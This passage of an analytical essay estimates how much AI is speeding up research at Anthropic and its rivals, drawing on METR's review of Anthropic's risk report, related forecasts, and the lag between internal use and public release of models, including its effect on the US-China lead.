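If Anthropic kept up that pace for a year while its rivals got no help from AI, it would gain about eight months, but its rivals have AI agents too. If they progress at 1.4 times the old rate and Anthropic at 1.9 times, Anthropic gains half a year of progress at the old rate each year, which its rivals could cover in about four months at their current speed. The true figure could be higher, because the 1.4 includes Anthropic's own models, or lower, because METR thinks Anthropic's earlier scores may have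 been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. Gaining four months a year would give Anthropic a valuable lead only if the gains kept accumulating.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks rivals could copy its methods if they knew them. In a public report in August, it had said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that report.

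The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to its research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed it. FutureSearch notes that Google says Gemini 4 Argon has not reached Google's own thresholds for automated AI research. The companies define their thresholds differently, so this is only weak evidence that Google is behind.

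METR's findings changed several forecasts. Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues now expect that AI will be able to replace a company's human researchers entirely in 2027. Kokotajlo had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano also now predicts very rapid progress very soon. These forecasts extrapolate from a trend that is only about a year old. They are consistent with Christiano's earlier case for smooth progress, because a feedback loop can become very fast without any single large jump.

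### How far ahead the unreleased models are

Epoch AI's public index has risen in almost a straight line since late 2024, even though METR found that Anthropic's rate of progress had doubled. One reason for the difference is that METR could include unreleased internal models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that, from released models alone, one could argue that progress took a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept the same pace. Adding the internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

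Companies rarely say when their staff start using a model, but some dates are known for two models. Anthropic still hadn't released Mythos Preview to the public 16 weeks after announcing it in April 2026. OpenAI was training Astra-class models by 20 July. Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI researchers' spending on AI rose steeply later that month, and guessed that this was when staff got the model. OpenAI had released it as GPT-6 Astra by 6 September, when Willison wrote, so the gap between staff use and release was probably about six weeks or less. That gap included part of a two-week period when OpenAI paused training to do safety work.

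At 1.9 times the old rate, six weeks brings as much progress as nearly three months used to, and 16 weeks as much as about seven months. Mythos Preview was unusual both because Anthropic held it back on security grounds and because it was such a large step. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates the step at more than eight months of progress in two months, but suggests that Anthropic may have trained the model with more computing power than the trend predicted. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, adds that the result could be a fluke, or that Anthropic could have been catching up after falling behind on the index. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggests that it is much larger. If size explains most of the step, Anthropic could not expect to repeat it every two months.

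AI companies can also do more than the public with the same model. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that these companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power ordinary users have.

A company can be ahead of the public without being ahead of its rivals, who have unreleased models of their own. If OpenAI and Anthropic both wait two months before releasing a model, neither gains on the other. Each used an unreleased model to find cryptographic weaknesses, within months of the other, which suggests that their private models were close in at least that skill.

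The delay between a company first using a model and releasing it matters more when one side releases its models sooner than the other. Estimates of the American lead over China compare released models and are mostly six to eight months. If American companies typically used their models for two to four months before release, and Chinese companies released theirs immediately, the real lead would be eight to twelve months. Chinese companies probably also use their models privately for a while, which would bring the real lead closer to the estimates.
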